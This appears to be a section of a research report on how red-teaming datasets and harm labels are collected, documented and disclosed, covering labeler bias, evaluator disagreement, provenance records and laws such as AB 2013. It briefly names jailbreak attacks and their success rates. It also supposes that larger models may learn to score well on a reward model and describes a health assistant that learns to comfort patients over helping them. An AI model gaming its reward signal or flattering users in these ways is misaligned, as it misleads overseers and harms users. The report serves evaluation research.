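Researchers often test new models with red-team prompts that someone else wrote. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who worked with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it.

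One interviewee built on the BeaverTails dataset and so inherited the criteria its researchers had worked out with a vendor's labelers. The interviewee also complained that most of the dataset's harmful requests reworded a smaller number of actions. Another interviewee found similar repetition in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Such repetition reduces the number of independent tests, as repeated attempts by one person do.

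Interviewees who made their own choices didn't always have firm grounds for them. One kept mostly requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another built a dataset about stigmas and kept the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people in the United States. A third struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

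Eight of the 22 used some form of human evaluation, and most interviewees had no specific criteria for choosing the evaluators. One described his evaluators only as well educated, with graduate degrees and a good understanding of English. None had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming. Many of these projects probably never had a documented selection rule, whether or not a vendor was involved.

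The interviews are better evidence about universities than about companies that buy from vendors. Fifteen interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, although the researchers had invited sixteen people who did. Companies may choose evaluators more carefully, but their reluctance to take part leaves outsiders with little evidence either way.

### Replies to the argument

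Labelers' random errors average out over a large dataset, but the effect of a rule in their guidelines does not. If careless labelers wrongly mark some replies harmful and miss about as many others, the harm rate stays nearly the same. A rule pushes every labeler in the same direction, so buying another 100,000 judgments won't correct the result. A research group that accepts all three premises could still argue that the effects are too small to matter. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a version of this argument in which labelers' inconsistencies average out, but that applies only to random errors.

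Even a consistent bias may not matter if the difference between two results is large enough. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing. By all eight evaluators' measurements, its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, so a reader can trust that ranking without knowing which evaluator is best.

Their comparison of the two Llama models under GCG was much less stable. By the first author's labels, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used evaluator, put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more dangerous. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after the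 researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The reply therefore works for large differences, but not for the gaps of a few points that often separate competing models.

How labelers made the training data largely doesn't matter if a separate evaluation shows that the model improved. If people with no connection to the training find fewer harmful replies under published guidelines, then the training worked by that standard, however strange the training labels were. For example, tests in the audit of the Helpful and Harmless data confirmed that the data increased refusals and also revealed an unwanted side effect.

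The evaluation also has to be independent of the signal used in training. Ganguli and colleagues scored how harmless each reply was with a reward model based on the red-team conversations. By this measure, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. But the researchers had trained those models to score well on the same reward model. The attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. The reward model's scores may have reflected something the attackers missed, or the larger models may have become better at scoring well on it. New labelers with their own guidelines could help settle this. If the evaluation also uses undocumented labels, the same argument applies to it.

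Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to a chatbot's safety, so a developer that gets few complaints still has reason to find out what its labelers meant by "harmful". Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of ordinary quality, because people notice a useless answer and go elsewhere. But the people who see a safety failure often have no reason to report it. Someone who gets help writing a phishing email is unlikely to complain, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If people made 10,000 such attempts a day and 0.3% succeeded, customer surveys would miss 30 successes a day.

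Users can also be satisfied with an answer that harms them. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to give patients answers that comfort them in the moment instead of answers that help them over time. The assistant would appear to work, and its ratings might even improve as its advice got worse. A developer can sell a chatbot without knowing much about its labels, but customer satisfaction doesn't justify a claim that the chatbot is safe.

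### Which claims survive

A group can support the claim "this training lowered this score" with very little documentation if the same labelers judge replies from before and after the training, in random order and without knowing which are which. Any strictness or leniency then affects both sets of replies. But if the group bought the 12% figure in March and the 4% figure in June, the labelers or guidelines may have changed in between. The score would still have fallen, but perhaps not because of the training.

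The claim that a model breaks its developer's rules less often needs more support. Readers need to see the rules and evidence that labelers applied them as the developer would. If that evidence is good, readers don't need to know the labelers' ages or politics.

Undocumented labels can't support the claim that "the model is harmless by people's standards." The claim depends on which people it refers to, and a reader who knows nothing about the labelers can't tell whether they resemble those people. Even a rate of 0% wouldn't support it if the vendor had removed the strictest labelers. The fall from 12% to 4% is good evidence that something changed, but the remaining 4% may not include everything the public would object to.

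Undocumented labels usually don't support the claim that one company's model is safer than a rival's, either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. Suppose one company reports a harm rate of 4% and its rival reports 7%, each using its own vendor. In the earlier filtering example, the harm rate for a single set of replies was 16% or 26% depending on which labelers the vendor kept, so differences in labeling alone could produce a three-point gap between two identical models.

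The two companies could compare their models' safety much better by giving both models the same prompts and having one group of labelers judge the shuffled replies. The result would show which model those labelers considered safer on those prompts. If a second group with different guidelines chose the same model, readers would have some reason to think the ranking didn't depend on one vendor's idea of harm.

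## Reasons for confidentiality, and the records that could still be kept

For one group of labelers to judge both companies' models, each company would have to share prompts, replies and guidelines with outsiders. Each might have good reasons to refuse, mainly trade secrets, labelers' privacy, dangerous content, leaked test questions and cost. Each of these reasons justifies withholding something, but not the whole provenance record.

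### Trade secrets

A research group may have spent months deciding which medical and chemical questions its model should answer, and a rival with the finished guidelines could skip that work. Vendors also have reason to keep their entrance tests confidential, since the tests stop working once applicants can look up the answers.

xAI made this argument when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that datasets and their usage are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its complaint, as quoted in National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI also argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" and that consumers care more about how well a product works than about its data.

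The judge in xAI's case accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. But he found xAI's claims too general, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from competitors' in ways that deserve protection. This is also a good test for labeling guidelines, since a company that wants to keep them secret should be able to point to the passages that would help a rival.

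In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) oppose the lawsuit and compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison is fair for a summary of training data, but a team that wants to replicate a harm rate also needs the labeling guidelines, which are more like a recipe. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger against publishing those guidelines than against AB 2013.

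A group can usually publish its guidelines after removing prices, client names and plans for unreleased products, because labelers rarely need these to judge a reply. The vendor can publish the pass mark for its test of labeler applicants, the number of attempts it allows and the share of applicants who passed, and it can release test questions once it retires them. Confidentiality still conflicts with reproducibility when a passage in the guidelines both determines labels and reveals a product. For example, a company preparing a chatbot for doctors might tell labelers to accept replies that give exact doses. It could withhold that passage until launch, when users will see the behavior anyway.

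Secrecy is also partly a choice. Wan and colleagues' transparency index scored companies on 34 indicators about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. IBM earned all 34 points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM may have less to lose than companies competing to build the most capable model, but its score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. Wan and colleagues also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. The risk of a lawsuit is a weaker reason to hide harm labels, which companies commission, than to hide text copied from websites.

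### Labelers' privacy

A labeler's file is a long list of opinions about race, religion, sex and politics. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a labeler could be in danger if neighbors learned which replies about gay people he had approved.

Replacing labelers' names with numbers removes the most obvious risk and still lets readers calculate the design effect or check whether the harm rate depends on one person. The group can publish demographics separately, for example as a harm rate for each region and age band.

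Detailed demographics can undo this protection. If 300 labelers come from ten countries and the file also gives five age bands, two genders and three levels of education, there are 300 possible combinations, an average of one labeler each. Someone who knew a colleague's age, country and degree could often find her row and read all her verdicts. If the file gave only three regions and three age bands, the average group would have about 33 people.

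Labeler numbers alone can also identify people. Suppose 300 labelers each judge 100 of the 10,000 pairs in the example order, with three labelers per pair. A coworker remembers two pairs that a labeler complained about in the chat channel and looks for a number that appears on both. Each of the other two people who judged the first pair has only about a 1% chance of having judged the second, so the coworker can identify her number about 98% of the time. A group that releases the pairs should therefore usually give the labeler numbers only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. It can still publish how widely harm rates varied between labelers.

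If a vendor has only four pharmacists, publishing their votes on medical replies could identify them, but combining their votes with the nurses' prevents the comparison readers need. A rule against reporting groups of fewer than ten people protects minorities from exposure but removes their views from the published results. Recruiting more people from the group solves both problems, though the client has to ask for this before labeling begins.

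### Dangerous content

Red-team transcripts may contain working instructions for a weapon, and guidelines that explain exactly where refusals begin can help an attacker word a request. A group can restrict access to the transcripts and the most sensitive examples so that approved researchers can read them but not copy them.

An organization that keeps the text of attempted attacks confidential can still publish an index of them, listing each attacker's ID number, the date, the model version, the kind of harm, the approach and the verdict. If it reported 1,000 attempts and no successes, readers could use the index to see whether 20 people had tried variations of one idea.

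The index is not enough for replication. If the group blanks out the quantities in a recipe for a poison, new labelers can't judge whether the recipe would have worked. If it leaves them in, only people with the right expertise and permission can see the transcript. There may be very few such people, and some may have judged the original attempts.

### Leaked test questions

If a safety test becomes public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and a model gives harmful replies to 12% of them. If 100 typical prompts leak and the model learns to refuse only those, its measured harm rate falls to 10.8%, although it is no safer on anything else. This is a realistic concern, since Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

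An outside inspector can check a private test without publishing it. The company gives the inspector the prompts, replies, votes and guidelines. The inspector recalculates the harm rate, has new labelers judge a sample, and publishes the results. On the day of the test, the company can publish a hash of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The inspector can then confirm that the file is the one the company used. When the company retires the test, it can release the prompts.

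Readers still have to trust an inspector whom the company may have chosen and paid, and each extra person who sees the prompts could leak them. Outside access to training data is also rare. The index gives a point for it, and according to the published totals, only IBM and possibly Writer earned that point.

### Cost

A university group with one doctoral student and a small grant may not be able to document every decision in a labeling project. It can save every existing file, such as the guidelines and raw votes, and investigate only a sample of what those files don't cover.

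In the example order, the vendor rejected 3,000 judgments. The group could ask for a random 300 of them, with the vendor's reasons. If 40% of the sample were "harmful" votes, compared with about 12% of the delivered votes, the difference would be far larger than the sample's margin of error of about five points. The group would then have good reason to ask whether the vendor had removed strict labelers.

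The group has to draw the sample itself, because a vendor could pick examples that make its checks look good. Sampling also works only if the vendor kept the rejected work. Saving records from the start is much easier than trying to reconstruct them a year later.

### A provenance record for a labeling order

A useful record needs six parts. The last column suggests who could see each one.

| Part of the record | What the vendor or client saves | Access |
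|---|---|---|
| Labeler numbers | One number per person, unchanged between batches, with region, languages and qualifications in a separate file | Approved researchers, with group totals public |
| Guidelines | Every dated version, training material, corrections sent by chat, and the labeling screen | Public, except for secret or dangerous passages |
| Raw labels | Every vote before merging, including ties and skipped items | Public where the items are safe to release |
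| Rejected work | The labels, the date of rejection and the reason | Approved researchers, with totals and harm rates public |
| Timestamps | When each judgment began and ended | Approved researchers, with dates and typical durations public |
| Shared set | Repeated judgments of the same items in every batch and by a second vendor | Results public, items private until retirement |

A screenshot of the labeling screen may not be enough to show how labels were collected, so a safety project should save the task's settings as well. On the CROWDAQ platform from Ning and colleagues, a question can be set to appear only after a particular answer to an earlier one, and the software can block a submission until it meets set rules. If a project asks for a written explanation only after a "harmful" vote, a hurried labeler may learn that "not harmful" is quicker, and a screenshot of the first question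 would not reveal this.

If part of the record is missing, the group should either explain why the information is unpublished or say that it is unknown and name the company that might have it.

The group can secure most of the record through its contract with the vendor:

- **Delivery.** The vendor sends the complete record with every batch, so the group has a copy if the vendor closes or the project team breaks up.
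- **Publication.** The group may publish the guidelines and labels after agreed removals.
- **Subcontractors.** Any company that recruits labelers for the vendor keeps the same records.
- **Changes.** The vendor reports any change to guidelines, checks, pay or time limits within a day.
- **Consent.** The vendor tells labelers what the group will save and publish, and who may see it.
- **Retention.** The vendor keeps the list that connects numbers to names in a separate, secure file for a fixed period, then deletes it.
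- **Payment.** The group withholds part of the fee until it has checked the record.

The last term matters because some of the vendors Lambert describes delivered only under threat. But a small group has less influence with vendors and may not be able to insist on all seven terms. It should probably prioritize the terms on delivery and publication, since it can't publish records it doesn't have or has agreed to keep secret.

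### What a shared set can detect

A client usually sends different items each week. If the harm rate falls one week, either the replies became less harmful or the labelers became more lenient. A shared set is a fixed group of items that the vendor mixes into every batch without telling labelers which ones they are. Because these items do not change, any change in their labels must come from the labeling.

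The five rounds of clothing reviews that Inel and colleagues examined show how useful this is. Agreement between labelers was 0.41 in the first round, fell to 0.20 in the fourth, and recovered to 0.36 in the fifth. Labelers in the fourth round also matched an answer key less often, although that difference did not seem to be significant. All five rounds used the same 20 reviews, so harder reviews cannot explain the drop in the fourth round.

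The choice of items for the shared set makes a large difference. Suppose the vendor in the modified example order, where a fifth of the pairs are borderline, loses its strict labelers before the fourth batch. The harm rate by majority vote falls from 18.5% to 14.3%. In a random shared set of 200 pairs, about 40 would be borderline, and the number marked harmful would fall from 37 to 29. Chance alone could produce a change of about that size, so the group would struggle to notice the shift.

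With 150 borderline pairs and 50 clear ones, the number of borderline pairs marked harmful would fall from 64 to 32. Chance would seldom cause a drop of more than about 15 if many people share the work, but it could cause larger changes if a few people do most of it. If one judgment in ten became a coin flip, about seven or eight of the 150 votes on the clear pairs would be wrong, whereas careful labelers would make almost no mistakes.

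The group can find borderline pairs by looking for split votes in the pilot. Some of those splits will be due to chance, and labelers will agree more on those pairs the next time they are labeled. The same statistical problem affected the second ImageNet. The group should therefore compare later batches with fresh votes from the first batch, not with the pilot votes it used to choose the pairs.

The rest of the record can help explain a change:

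| What happens to the shared set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Its labels stay the same while the harm rate on other items changes | The other items really differ |
| The same labelers change their verdicts after a new version of the guidelines | The new version changed the rule |
| Returning labelers give the same verdicts, but new ones differ | The pool of labelers changed |
| Errors increase on clear items | Labelers became careless or misunderstood the task |
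| Two vendors with the same guidelines give different verdicts | Their labelers, training or checks differ |

A difference between two vendors doesn't show which one is right, and vendors that agree may share a mistake. The set also can't detect a problem that was present in both vendors' work from the first batch, or one that affects a kind of harm missing from the set. Labelers who learn to recognize the set's items may label them more carefully than the rest.

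Labeling 200 pairs three times in each batch of a six-batch order requires 3,000 judgments beyond those the group already needs. A second vendor adds 600, bringing the additional judgments to 12% of the original 30,000. Using the set in only three batches would halve the number of additional judgments.

### Labelers' workload and recent tasks

Labelers' standards may also change during a single day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distress changes which answers people prefer. They predict that labelers under strain will favor answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice.

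This could bias a reward model even if only some labelers were affected. Suppose 20% of judgments come from labelers under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%. The overall preference for that answer rises to 53%, and the gap between the two reward scores grows by about 0.12 points. Collecting more labels would not correct this, just as it would not correct a biased rule in the guidelines.

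Nobody has shown that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their idea as a hypothesis, and most of their evidence about strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, not from those who compare answers. They also propose a pilot study of published models, but it would measure only how comforting the models' answers are, not whether tired or distressed labelers were the cause.

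Their paper still usefully lists what preference data usually leaves out: what labelers saw earlier, how long they had worked, their breaks, workload and support, and how the vendor assigned tasks. Much of this requires no extra monitoring. With a fixed ID for each labeler, timestamps and the category of each item, a researcher can calculate how long someone had been working and how many violent items they had just read. The vendor would need to supply records of any work the labeler did on its other projects and of the support it offered.

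A vendor could test the hypothesis directly by placing the shared items at random near the beginning or end of shifts. If people judge the same items differently near the end, the timing of the work is a likely cause. A second experiment could place some shared items after disturbing material and others after harmless material. Researchers would need ethical approval for this, and records of individuals' distress should never be public. Neither test requires the keystroke and mouse-movement data that privacy campaigners accuse Scale of collecting.

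### What existing templates ask

Researchers can base part of the record on existing questionnaires and checklists. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first released in 2018, is a general questionnaire about how people made a dataset and what they intend it for. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) is specifically about human labeling. The major conference communities NeurIPS, in machine learning, and ACL, in language processing, also use checklists for authors. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes the NeurIPS questions from 2021.

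| Information | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets | NeurIPS, 2021 | ACL, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Not directly | Yes | Yes, with screenshots | Yes, with screenshots |
| Dated versions of the instructions | No | No | No | No |
| Source of labelers | Type of worker | Platform and reasons for choosing it | No | Recruitment method |
| Labelers' backgrounds | No | Group statistics | No | Basic demographics and location |
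| Pay | Yes | Yes | Hourly wage and total | Yes |
| Individual votes | Whether raw data was saved | How votes relate to final labels | No | No |
| Rejected work, with reasons | General question about cleaning | General question about quality | No | No |
| Dates of labeling | Overall period | No | No | No |
| Repeated labeling of shared items | No | No | No | No |

CrowdWorkSheets is the best starting point for safety data because it includes questions about how labelers' views and circumstances could affect the labels. But none of the four calls for dated guidelines, the reason for each rejection or a shared set. Even if a group completed any of them accurately, a second team might still be unable to explain why the harm rate changed halfway through an order.

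Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest a good minimum for papers with little space. They consider ten facts relevant to every labeling task: the guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of labelers, number of items, pay and filtering. Their list describes the labelers better than the NeurIPS questions do, but like those questions, it covers a project as a whole and has no place for changes between batches.

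Direct checklist questions can improve reporting, but not always. Hawkins and Mittelstadt examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdworkers. In 2020, 4 of 34 papers (12%) reported pay. In 2021, once the conference checklist included a question about pay, 26 of 48 (54%) did. The checklist also included a question about ethics review, but the share of papers reporting one only rose from 18% to 19%. It had no question about demographics, which 12% of papers reported in 2020 and 10% in 2021. The comparison covers only one year before and one after, but the rise in pay reporting is too large to be chance. The later ACL checklist, which covers more of the record, produced no clear jump in overall reporting.

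### HelpSteer and PRISM

Some datasets already come with much of this record. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain human ratings and comparisons of answers for training reward models. For HelpSteer2 (2024), NVIDIA named Scale AI as the vendor, published the guidelines, and had at least three people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. When the raters disagreed strongly, NVIDIA added more raters and averaged the three ratings that agreed most.

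This rule can change a result as well as remove noise. If five people rate an answer 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, the rule keeps the first three ratings, and their average rounds to 1. The average of all five would round to 2. Like the filters described earlier, the rule also raises agreement automatically. NVIDIA later released the individual ratings, so other researchers can test different rules.

The released ratings don't include an ID number for each labeler, so readers can't check how much the results depend on a few people. There is also no list of the people Scale rejected. The guidelines mostly concern helpfulness, so they would not settle many disputes about harm.

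HelpSteer3 (2025) includes separate preferences and written reasons for each comparison. NVIDIA used two vendors to collect them. Scale's labelers handled general, science and programming tasks, while those from Translated, a language-services company, handled the multilingual ones. Readers can't compare the vendors, because any difference could come from the languages. If both had judged a few hundred of the same items, NVIDIA could have measured the difference directly.

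PRISM (2024) provides more information about its labelers, whom Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries and links each person's pseudonymous ID to their survey answers, their conversations with chatbots and the scores they gave. Researchers can use it to check whether one person scores consistently or whether people from different regions want different things.

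PRISM also shows the drawbacks of this detail. The only participant from a small country could be easy to recognize from their age, religion and job. And because people wrote their own prompts, different people rarely scored the same answers. If participants in Kenya gave lower scores than participants in Britain, the Kenyan participants might have had stricter standards or asked harder questions. Having everyone score a shared set of conversations would help separate these explanations.

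HelpSteer shows that a large company can name its vendor and publish guidelines and individual votes. PRISM shows that researchers can release pseudonymous ID numbers with participants' consent, though PRISM's team recruited those participants itself. Neither project shows whether a vendor would provide this much information about safety work.

### Disclosure laws in late 2026

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court passage quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data.

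One of the twelve topics directly concerns labels, and requires the developer to describe the types used in any labeled dataset. The statute defines training to include testing and fine-tuning, so the requirement can cover human grades from a safety test. But a developer can describe its labels as "harmful" and "not harmful" without explaining how labelers chose between them. The topic on cleaning covers changes made by the developer, not labels a vendor discarded before delivery. The law doesn't require developers to disclose labeling guidelines, labelers' demographics or their individual votes.

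Enforcement is also limited. According to Mondaq, AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state attorney general has to use California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without going to court.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, lost its request for a temporary block in March 2026. The judge did not rule that the law was constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and asked it on November 18 to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

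The appeal could affect stronger laws too. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI claims that the law unlawfully compels it to speak, that disclosure destroys its property, and that the law is too vague. The speech claim has the widest reach. The lower court required the state to have a valid interest in the information, while xAI wants a much stricter test that few disclosure laws might survive. California wants a more lenient one. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the argument, made in a brief supporting greater transparency, that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws, but it could still make companies less willing to publish guidelines.

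The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce it from August 2, 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The EU template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not data used only for testing. It divides content mainly by origin, such as public datasets, private datasets from other companies, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Labels from a vendor could count as private data, for which a general description is often enough. The template has no fields for who the labelers were, what guidelines they followed or which votes were removed. A developer that trained a safety filter on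 the 30,000 harm judgments could probably describe them in its EU summary as safety labels bought from another company.
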